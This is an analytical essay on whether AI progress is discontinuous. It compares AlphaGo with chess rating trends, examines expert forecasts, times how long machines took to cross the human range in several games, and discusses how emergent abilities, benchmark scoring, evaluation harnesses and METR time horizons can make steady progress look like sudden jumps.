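The record for computer chess is better and smoother than the one for Go. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has published ratings since 1984, based on thousands of games between programs on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, which found no ten-year jump in chess, uses the rating of the best program at the end of each year up to 2018 and assumes that ratings rose in a straight line.

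The largest jump, in 2008, was only four years ahead of the trend. Even that came partly from a new version of Rybka, then the leading program, and partly from the association starting to test some programs on a much faster computer. The average program on the list gained about 120 points at that time, mostly because of the new computer.

At the long-run rate, AlphaGo was further ahead of its trend than anything in 34 years of chess ratings. But the two records measure different things, because the SSDF uses standard hardware so that nobody can climb its chess list by buying a bigger machine. Such a list could not include Deep Blue, which ran on special chips. A similar list for Go would have left out AlphaGo's cluster and might have included only the version with one GPU, which was less than a year ahead of the trend at the long-run rate. A chess record that included every machine, however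 expensive, might also have looked less smooth.

AlphaGo was a moderate discontinuity in the strength of the best Go program. The jump was most likely equal to about four to seven years of progress at the earlier rate, though it could be ten or more if the slowdown is treated as the trend. It was much smaller than the jumps of a century or more that AI Impacts found for nuclear weapons and the transatlantic telegraph. With hardware held equal, AlphaGo may not have been much of a discontinuity.

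### Who expected it

DeepMind has long described AlphaGo as about ten years early. Silver and Hassabis wrote in 2016 that experts had thought a program that could beat a top professional was at least a decade away, and Hassabis repeated in 2026 that the win came "a decade before many experts thought possible".

Some experts had thought that a program's win over a professional was still years away. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had told *Wired* that it would take about ten years. Kierulf (2016), who wrote the Go program SmartGo, said in *Google’s AlphaGo Beats Professional Go Player*, published on the day of the announcement, that he had expected it to be at least five years away and more likely ten. He had been right that tree search would be essential, but wrong to think that programs would need more Go-specific methods.

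Others expected a superhuman Go program sooner. At a conference in early 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long it would take to build one. Bowling said five years at most. At a gathering of game AI researchers at about the same time, people generally agreed that Google or a similar company could speed up progress with a serious effort. In December 2014, *MIT Technology Review* reported in a headline that neural networks looked set to thrash the best human players.

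The best forecast came from Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer. In 2011 he extrapolated the progress of Go programs and concluded that they would pass the best humans in four years, which was about a year too early.

| Forecaster | When | Expected wait | Error, taking March 2016 as the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamashita | 2011 | 4 years | About 1 year too early |
| Bowling | Early 2015 | 5 years at most | None, since he gave only a maximum |
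| Coulom | Before AlphaGo | About 10 years | Several years too late |
| Kierulf | Before AlphaGo | At least 5 years, more likely 10 | Several years too late |

Brundage takes this as a reason to trust simple models over experts' intuitions, and cites other forecasting research that supports this. He also notes that nobody had properly surveyed Go experts, so the claim that they thought a machine victory was another decade away rests on the experts that journalists or companies chose to quote.

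He is probably a little hard on Coulom. A program at 6 dan in 2015 was still three stones below the best professionals. Closing that gap would take about five years at the long-run rate, which is Bowling's maximum, and at least nine at the rate of the slowdown, which is roughly Coulom's estimate. Coulom may have been extrapolating too, from his most recent years as a programmer.

Yamashita was also somewhat lucky. Progress slowed after he made his forecast, and programs fell behind his trend line until AlphaGo jumped back to it. Brundage concedes that if Yamashita had redone the calculation in early 2015, he would probably have predicted a later date. Lee's defeat came slightly later than the 2011 trend implied, but years earlier than the 2015 trend did. A forecast can therefore get the date right even when progress is uneven.

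The surprised experts had mostly failed to foresee the method. About a year before the announcement, Ingo Althöfer, a mathematician who had worked on computer Go for years, had advised a colleague not to make neural networks a central topic of a research proposal. He wrote to the mailing list afterwards that his intuition had rarely been so wrong. A programmer recalled that a friend with a doctorate in neural networks had told him they would probably not generalise well in Go. The programmer suspected that this prediction failed because the large networks of 2015 behaved differently from the small ones on which people had based their opinions.

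The same thing happened on a smaller scale between January and March 2016. Baudis studied AlphaGo's games against Fan and said he would bet on Lee, because AlphaGo seemed to have no new way of reading out long, complicated fights. Brundage extrapolated DeepMind's figures for how strength rose with the number of GPUs, from two seconds a move to the equivalent of about five minutes. This gave a rating of roughly 3500, Lee's level, without counting any improvements DeepMind might have made since October. He gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning and published this the day before the first game.

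AlphaGo's success therefore came earlier than forecasters expected, but by less than the decade usually claimed. The surprise was largest among people who judged what Go programs could do by the methods they knew. It was small or absent among people who extrapolated from past progress or considered what a big company could do with a large budget. Almost all of this information was public before January 2016, but DeepMind's own progress was secret, and nobody outside the company could have accounted for the five months of work between Fan's defeat and Lee's.

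## How long machines stay near human level

In October 2015 AlphaGo was probably too weak to beat Lee Sedol, and by the following March it was too strong for him. A machine can pass a champion quickly without any break in the trend. The time it spends near human level depends on how wide the human range is and how fast machines are improving:

crossing time = width of the human range / rate of progress

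For chess, AI Impacts counts from 1957, when the Bernstein program, the first complete chess program, seems to have played at a rating of about 800. The count ends in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, passing the human record of 2882. Machines therefore took 49 years to gain the 2,082 points from 800 to the human record, or about 42 points a year. The table shows how long they would have taken at faster rates. Its last column gives the time for a champion's expected score against the best program to fall from 90% to 10%, which requires the program to gain about 763 points.

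| Rate of progress | From beginner (800) to the human record | From professional level (2200) to the human record | Champion's expected score falls from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, about 42 points a year | 49 years | 16 years | 18 years |
| Five times as fast | 9.8 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| Ten times as fast | 4.9 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

If machines improved at ten times the historical rate, a human champion would go from clear favourite to almost certain loser in less than two years, even without progress accelerating from year to year.

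Chess programs didn't slow down when they reached the level of the best humans. By July 2020 the top program was rated 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006. These ratings come from games between programs, so comparisons with human ratings are rough.

### How far apart people are

Nobody can do this calculation for intelligence in general, because there is no agreed scale. People also disagree about how much of such a scale humans would cover.

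Yudkowsky thinks human intelligence covers very little of the full range of intelligence. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he says people picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein because they deal only with other people. On a line that also included mice, chimpanzees and superhuman machines, those two would be at almost the same point. Their brains have the same parts, and Einstein had at most a few minor genetic advantages.

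The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the same pattern in a talk quoted in CSER's *Nick Bostrom TED talk*. He imagined that it would take many years of hard work to build a machine at the level of a mouse, and many more to reach a chimpanzee and then the village idiot, but that a machine would surpass the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later". According to *Plenty of room above us*, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge would answer "Yes, but only briefly" when asked whether computers will ever be as smart as humans.

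Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006 and told him that Einstein should be far off to the right. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* also finds a wide range, at least in performance. William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The forum post *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* adds that the median practitioner of many mental tasks is often close to beginner level.

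AI Impacts points out that breaking one random part can make a machine much worse, even if the machine was hard to design and would be hard to improve. Similarly, harmful mutations keep arising in people, so some people would be much less able than others with similar brains, however hard it was to build a better brain. The group therefore concludes that the variation among people is little evidence of how fast AI will progress.

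Yudkowsky compares the designs of brains, while AI Impacts compares what people achieve, so they are partly measuring different things. How long a machine stays near human level depends on how much work developers need to move it through the human range, and neither comparison measures that directly.

AlphaGo gives a rough idea of how long a machine might take to cross part of the human range in Go, which depends on how fast computing budgets grow. Extra hardware alone took the program from amateur to professional strength, and Brundage suggested that humans may therefore occupy a fairly small band of possible skill. But the largest version had 280 times as many graphics processors as the smallest. If the price of computing halves every two years, a developer with a fixed budget would need about 16 years to afford that increase. If computing grows as fast as it did for AI training between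 2012 and 2017 (300,000-fold, largely through higher spending), the same increase takes a little over two years.

Intelligence may also not fit on a single scale. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes assume that all minds can be ranked on a line. Scott Alexander gave a counterexample in his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He thought the self-driving cars of the time were already better than people at judging distances and reacting quickly, but worse at coping with ice or animals on the road. On average, they fell somewhere between the worst and the best drivers.

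Alexander found it surprising that such averages fall within the human range so often. One of his readers replied that people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance of winning. If so, the record includes too few cases where machines went from useless to unbeatable almost at once.

### Crossing times so far

AI Impacts has dated when machines crossed the human range in several tasks besides chess and Go. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) covers draughts, or checkers, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers the labelling of photographs. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) covers a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map they can only partly see. The table also includes Atari video games, for which Brundage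 gives a rough period near human level rather than a start and an end.

| Task | Machines at beginner level | Machines at or above expert level | Years | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 | The early ratings have no clear source |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 | Early programs rarely played rated people |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | The program never beat the best player |
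| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 | The losing professional was not the world's best |
| Labelling photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | The "expert" was one trained annotator |
| Atari games | Not dated | About 2014 to 2015 | 1 or 2 near human level | The human testers had little practice |

The date when machines surpassed the best human at draughts is debatable. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. Chinook took the title by default. Tinsley was much better than any other human player, so Chinook may well have surpassed everyone else some time earlier.

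StarCraft is even less clear. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, who finished about 13th in that year's international circuit. Many observers complained that it won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any person could. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks they were mostly right. DeepMind then limited a later version to 22 actions every five seconds and made it move its view around the map like a human player. That version outperformed 99.8% of players, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*, so it was very high in the human range but not necessarily above it. AI Impacts' date of 2018 is therefore too early if the machine has to win on strategy alone.

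Atari games look like the strongest example of machines passing human level quickly. Researchers score a program on each game so that 100% equals a professional game tester's score. By March 2016 the median score across several dozen games was well above 100%, and the mean was around 600%. Brundage concluded that programs had been near human level only around 2014 and 2015, and that once they reached it in a game, they usually passed it soon afterwards. He extrapolated the trend and gave an 80% chance that the best median score would be between 300% and 500% at the end of 2017. When he checked his forecasts, he reported that the score had fallen within that range.

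He was wrong about one game, Montezuma's Revenge, for which he had given a 70% chance of a clearly superhuman score by the same date. The median does not measure how badly a program does on its worst games. No program beat the human baseline on all 57 games until 2020, when DeepMind announced Agent57 (Grace 2020, *Atari early*). So machines passed the baseline quickly in the typical game but needed about five more years to pass it in every game. The baseline was also modest, since the testers had practised each game for only about two hours.

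### Poker, Stratego and Diplomacy

Chess and Go players see the whole board, but poker players have to act without knowing their opponents' cards, and bluffing can make a bad hand valuable. In spring 2015 four professionals beat Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Claudico lost about 9 big blinds per 100 hands across 80,000 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). Twenty months later, in January 2017, its successor, Libratus, won nearly 15 big blinds per 100 hands across 120,000 hands against four leading professionals, two of whom had also played Claudico.

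Games with more players are harder, partly because what works against one opponent may fail against five. In 2019 Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, played 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals. It won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of about half that. The margin was much less certain than Libratus's.

These matches don't show how long programs took to pass through the full range of human skill. The post *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that researchers test some programs only against experts, which makes it hard to tell when those programs passed beginners and average players.

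Stratego is a board game in which players can't see the ranks of their opponent's pieces. In April 2022, DeepMind's DeepNash played 50 ranked games against expert players on the online platform Gravon, winning 42 and reaching third place in the site's all-time ranking. These results didn't show that it could beat a champion. In November 2025, Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported that their program Ataraxos had played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, one of the most successful Stratego players ever. It won 15, drew four and lost one. They said it had cost only a few thousand dollars to train.

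In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and nobody has to keep a promise. Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a program for planning moves, entered an anonymous online league in 2022 and played 40 games against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, about twice that of its opponents, and it finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. These were fast games with short negotiations, and finishing in the top 10% of a league is well short of beating the world's best players.

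In 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games between people and Cicero. Cicero consistently outplayed them, but mainly through its choice of moves, because it was still poor at deceiving and persuading. General-purpose language models have since played Diplomacy, but often only against one another, so those games don't show how the models compare with strong human players.

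### Where the clock starts and stops

The crossing times depend a good deal on when anyone tried seriously. If a few hobbyists work on a game for 25 years and a large company then finishes the job in five, the crossing is recorded as taking 30 years. StarCraft may be such a case. AI Impacts counts from the game's release because people who write StarCraft programs think a simple one could always have beaten a novice. Yet when Brundage made his forecasts for 2017, neural networks had played little part in StarCraft competitions. He gave a 50% chance that a machine would beat a professional by the end of 2018, and AlphaStar did so in December 2018.

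The time machines spend near human level also depends on who counts as a beginner. In chess, starting from a rating of 1500, roughly an average player, instead of 800 would shorten that time from 49 years to about 33 at the same average rate of improvement. For labeling photographs, AI Impacts asked five people to try the test, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among five guesses. They scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. AlexNet scored about 85% in 2012, which was better than the median person but not the best of the five.

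An annotator who had studied the categories was at the other end of that range, getting 5.1% of 1,500 images wrong. A Microsoft network reached an error rate of 4.5% in 2015. Because the annotator's sample was so small, that error rate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, as large as the network's lead. A more talented or better trained person might also have done better, because people don't compete at labelling these pictures.

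The best humans can also improve after machines surpass them. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) studied 750,990 moves by 1,242 professional Go players from 2015 to 2019, using a Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning. Before a strong program became publicly available in February 2017, the average move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's choice. Afterwards the gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30%. Players made fewer large errors, and younger players improved more than older ones.

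The essayist Karlsson describes related work by Shin, Kim and Kim, which suggests that Go professionals learned more than which moves to copy. About 40% of their improvement came from moves they could have memorised from the machine, and 60% came from moves that differed from its choices. Karlsson first wrote that the weakest professionals had become better than the strongest players before AlphaGo. He withdrew the claim after Gwern pointed out that the graph showed only the average quality of moves.

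Karlsson also says that the quality of professional play barely changed between 1950 and the mid-2010s. That plateau wasn't the limit of human ability, though people could easily have taken it for one. Better human play has still changed the crossing times very little. Magnus Carlsen's record chess rating, which AI Impacts thinks he owes partly to learning from programs, is only 31 points above Kasparov's old record. At their historical rate, machines gained that many points in about nine months. In Go, people have improved but haven't caught up with machines.

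### Whether crossings have become shorter

The two quick crossings in the table took place after 2010, while draughts and chess took about four decades or more. This comparison is biased towards showing that crossings are getting shorter, because a crossing that began in 2012 can't have finished yet if it takes thirty years. Suppose machines entered the human range in ten tasks in 2012, and five take three years to cross while five take thirty. In 2026, the finished crossings would average three years, but the average for all ten would be 16.5.

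How long machines take to surpass people at recognizing photographs can depend greatly on how broad the task is. On one test, machines took three years to pass the human annotator, which they did in 2015. But AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reported that, after more than a decade, people still outperformed object recognition models in real-world use.

There is better evidence that general training methods have shortened the last part of some crossings of the human range. Chess programmers spent decades improving evaluation rules and search for one game. AlphaZero reached a rating just below 3500 in 2017 with much the same method it used for Go. Atari researchers could apply one learning algorithm to dozens of games instead of starting again for each one. When a method already works elsewhere, a program may enter a new field near the top of the human range and spend very little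 time at beginner level.

General-purpose models can play games that nobody designed them for, but they don't always pass quickly through the human range. So far they haven't in Slay the Spire, a single-player card game with a ladder of difficulty levels. *Hurtling through 2026*, a forum post that checks predictions about AI, reports that agents in one project won six of ten runs at the lowest level and none of 21 two levels higher, even with software built specially for the game. The research group Epoch AI got better results with the first version of the game, though the post's author still considers those results far below the level of the best human players.

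## Whether sudden jumps in scores are jumps in ability

Winning is a natural measure of strength in games. For most other abilities, people have to choose the tasks and a scoring rule, and the scoring rule alone can make steady progress look sudden.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and a system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing the task is p^20.

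| Reliability per step | Correct steps on average | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

Between the first row and the last, the number of correct steps rises by less than a quarter, while the chance of finishing the task rises about seventyfold. Someone who counts only finished tasks would therefore see a useless system become fairly dependable, even though checking every step would show a decent system getting somewhat better.

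A system that notices its own mistakes will do better than the formula implies, and a misunderstanding at the start can ruin every later step. The formula also gives a system an even chance of finishing a task of ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is about 14 steps at 95% reliability per step, 27 at 97.5% and 55 at 98.75%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles this length, so if the error rate falls by the same percentage every year, the length grows exponentially.

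### Emergent abilities in language models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and said nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and some kinds of translation as examples. Typically, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain size, then do much better. Not every task showed this pattern. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the 2022 study of BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, used one indicator of steady improvement and another of breakthroughs.

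In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo answered that many of these jumps came from the choice of measure. If a grader accepts an answer only when every word or digit is right, the score jumps, even though the probability that the model gives to each correct word rises smoothly over the same range of model sizes. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains the effect with the curve x^n, which stays flat for a long time before climbing steeply when n is large, as in the 20-step task, where n = 20. With only a few model sizes on the graph, the climb looks like a sudden jump.

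Steady gains in the reliability of each step can produce a sudden jump in whole-task success. This is a good reason to doubt that the jumps are unpredictable, but it doesn't show they are unreal, because whole-task success is often what matters. A bank can't use an account number with 19 correct digits out of 20. A developer who tracks each step may see the change coming, but the customer still goes from a product that almost never works to one that usually does.

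A smooth measure can also mislead. Critics of emergence have used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) considers two models that give the same probabilities whatever the question. With four options, a model that always gives option A 100% averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, although neither has any ability to answer the questions.

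Du and colleagues think a multiple-choice measure should reflect whether a model can tell right options from wrong ones. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they found that abilities appeared once a model's general error in predicting text fell to a tipping point, and that the tipping point remained when they used continuous measures. They therefore define emergence by that error rather than by the model's size.

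Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found jumps that depend on luck in training. They compared training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On some tasks, one group of runs learned the ability and the other did not. Larger models were more likely to learn it, and this likelihood changed continuously with size.

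Suppose a training run scores 90% if the model learns a task and 25% if it doesn't. At three successive model sizes, 20%, 50% and 80% of runs succeed, so the average score rises evenly from 38% to 57.5% to 77%. A company that trains one model of each size might get 25%, 25% and 90%. The jump between the last two models is real, but with a different random seed it could have come at a different size. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with continuous measures.

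*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces such jumps to attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words it draws on. When a few heads learn the right pattern, the probability of the correct next word rises sharply, both during training and from one model size to the next. The researchers could bring out an ability before the model would have learned it on its own by altering a small set of heads.

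Models' overall prediction error falls smoothly as they grow, even if individual abilities appear abruptly, because thousands of small abilities appearing at different times can add up to a smooth total. A forecaster can therefore predict the overall error correctly and still have no idea when a particular ability will appear.

### A steep test and a steady index

The recent record contains the same disagreement on a larger scale.

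| Measure | What it consists of | Recent record |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Unfamiliar interactive games | Best score 0.50% in March 2026, 30.2% in July, 62.7% in September |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics problems | Best score about 5% in July 2025, 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected set |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Results from many benchmarks on one scale | 14 to 16 points a year, after a faster rate began in 2024 |

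ARC-AGI-3 continues the series of tests that Chollet started in 2019. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable objects. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the test only if at least two of them finished it. So the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

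A machine's score on each level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a typical successful tester needed and a is the number the machine needed. A machine that needs twice as many actions as the tester scores 25%, and one that needed ten times as many would score 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the last is worth five times as much as the first, and a player can reach it only by finishing the other four. Using fewer actions on the levels it finishes can't make up for the levels a machine never completes.

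Suppose a system finishes half of the levels it reaches and takes twice as many actions as people do. Its expected score is about 3%. If it finishes 80% of the levels with a quarter more actions than people, it scores about 29%, and if it finishes 90% with as many actions as people, it scores about 69%. These figures are invented, but they are close to the actual record after the spring, and none of the improvements between them is very large.

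Scores near the bottom of the scale are also a poor measure of ability. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both below the 0.50% that the older Opus 4.6 scored at launch. The newer models may have been better at parts of the task without finishing enough levels to score higher.

But the games provide some evidence of a real threshold. ARC Prize had expected that machines would need much more trial and error than people to solve a new game. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, leading models show something closer to an on-off pattern, in which they generally play a game about as efficiently as people once they grasp how it works. With the more favourable of two harnesses, GPT-6 Astra, the September model, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg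 Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra's performance a "meaningful step change". ARC Prize added that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that it does not claim Astra is a general intelligence.

FrontierMath Tier 4, run by Epoch AI, consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. A nearly correct solution gets no credit, so scores can jump for the same reason as in the 20-step task. The comparison over 14 months is also imperfect because Epoch replaced the original 50 problems in June 2026 with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in many FrontierMath problems. A mistake in the official answer can make a correct solution count as wrong, so some of the low scores may have been too low.

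The Epoch Capabilities Index is built to compare models that did not all take the same tests. A statistical model estimates each system's capability, C, together with the difficulty, D, and slope, s, of each benchmark, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

The slope measures how quickly scores rise as capability (C) passes the difficulty of the test. As with Elo ratings, only differences in C are meaningful.

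With this formula, the jump on FrontierMath and the steady rise in the index can reflect the same progress. For a score to go from 5% to 97.6%, s × (change in C) has to be about 6.65. At 15 points a year, C rises by 17.5 points in 14 months, so a slope (s) of 0.38 would be enough. The odds of solving a problem would then double with every 1.8-point rise in C. That slope is plausible if the problems are about equally hard, as problems in one tier should be, because they would all come within reach at about the same time.

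Scores on recent benchmarks often rise steeply, partly because of how people design the tests. A new test is useful only if it is hard for current models, so scores start near zero. Once models do well on it, researchers move on to a harder one. The index combines these tests to show the longer trend.

An index can also mislead, because an average can hide a real jump in one area. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that at launch Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did better on long pieces of knowledge work and worse on some other tests. But on ARC-AGI-3, with the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

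The foundation's earlier test, ARC-AGI-1, had shown something similar. Language models became far larger from 2019 to 2024 but did not get good at its puzzles until OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. A new method brought this change, much as Gwern describes for Go.

A jump can also come from practice on a particular kind of test. The foundation believes that developers' training data covered ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 heavily, whether or not they intended it. During one check, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's usual code of numbers for colours, though the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but can't rule it out.

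### The effect of the harness

ARC Prize gave Astra two scores on the same day, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. The 37-point difference does not measure progress over time.

The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", far more than it scored at maximum effort on the standard harness. On the games it solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter.

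A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh. According to the paper, the set-up also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its point about memory.

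Some of the early failures on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore have happened because models did not retain earlier information. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness made by Nvidia. A fair account of the jump would also need scores for all the older models with the adapter. Without them, comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, doesn't separate the effect of the new model from that of the new harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison.

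A harness made for particular games can raise a model's score on one game and not on another. The foundation tested one such harness with Opus 4.6. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a 100% score on the public games, but its results are self-reported, and ARC Prize's own demonstration harness gets 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

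The standard harness is better for tracking progress because it is the same for every company, but the adapter is closer to what customers use.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results to estimate the probability of success at different task lengths. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for five hours, or that it reliably completes everything a person can do in that time.

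This measure avoids some of the problems with percentages because it has no ceiling as long as METR can find longer tasks. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, rising in a fairly straight line on a logarithmic scale. A steady percentage fall in errors could explain this, since by the 20-step arithmetic it would produce exactly this kind of growth.

METR warns against reading too much into single results. When it revised the measure in January 2026, it called the confidence intervals "still very wide" (METR, 2026). The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. The trend also depends somewhat on the mix of tasks.

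These uncertainties are large enough to create or hide a jump. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes a forecaster who expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours at the end of the year. Opus 4.5's horizon was then about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, which already put the forecast in doubt. At one doubling every seven months, a rise from five to 12 hours takes almost nine months, so Opus 4.6 was about six months ahead of the trend. With a doubling time of four months, it was less than three months ahead. Since 2.3 times five hours is about 12 hours, measurement error could account for the whole increase.

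METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks than before. Its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as Astra can now finish tasks of about a working week, and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate. This is very fast, but it still looks like a steeper trend rather than a single leap.

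The horizons are also measured only on the kinds of task METR uses. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse on work that required judgement, and that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

OpenAI's internal data gives much shorter horizons than METR's. According to OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, its agents' estimated success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore have an even chance of success on tasks of about two to four hours or slightly less, whereas METR's tasks suggest a working week.

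Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that the gap between them and real work is growing. He makes a good case about the level of ability, but the data gives less support to the idea that performance on real work is standing still, because OpenAI's success rates roughly doubled or more in seven months. The agents and tasks also differ from METR's, so part of the gap may have other causes.

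### Evidence that would show a real discontinuity

ARC-AGI-3 has only about six months of results before Astra, several of them close to zero, so nobody can say how many years ahead of a trend Astra's impressive jump was. The Epoch index has a longer record, and Astra's score there was roughly on trend.

On that index, a ten-year discontinuity would be a sudden gain of about 150 points. A model that gained 15 or 30 points more than expected would be only one or two years early, but people would notice, given how much language models have changed in two years.

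Secret models make the trend harder to see, as they did with AlphaGo. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's review of Anthropic, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step at Anthropic's Mythos model and no other change in pace. He thinks that adding the unreleased models shows the whole trend line has become steeper.

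METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports a faster rate of improvement, but Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence from the public version. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmarks, which is separate from Epoch's, the estimate is 1.9 times. METR adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low.

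Even if METR is right, a company that progresses at twice its old speed for a year ends up only one year ahead of its old trend. If the speed keeps doubling, the consequences could be enormous, but this would be the acceleration Christiano described rather than a sudden jump from one model to the next.

To show that a model's ability has suddenly jumped, researchers would need to test it and several predecessors, including unreleased ones, on the same private tasks with the same harness. They should choose tasks on which the older models score well above zero, and record how reliably each model completes individual steps as well as whether it finishes. If step reliability has followed its earlier trend, the jump in finished tasks is a result of compounding, since a model that completes each step independently with probability p finishes a 20-step task with probability p^20. If step reliability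 has also jumped, including on unrelated tests that the developer had no chance to train for, the ability itself has probably jumped. A second training run with a different seed would show whether the developer had found a better method or had been lucky.

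## What carries over from games to open-ended tasks

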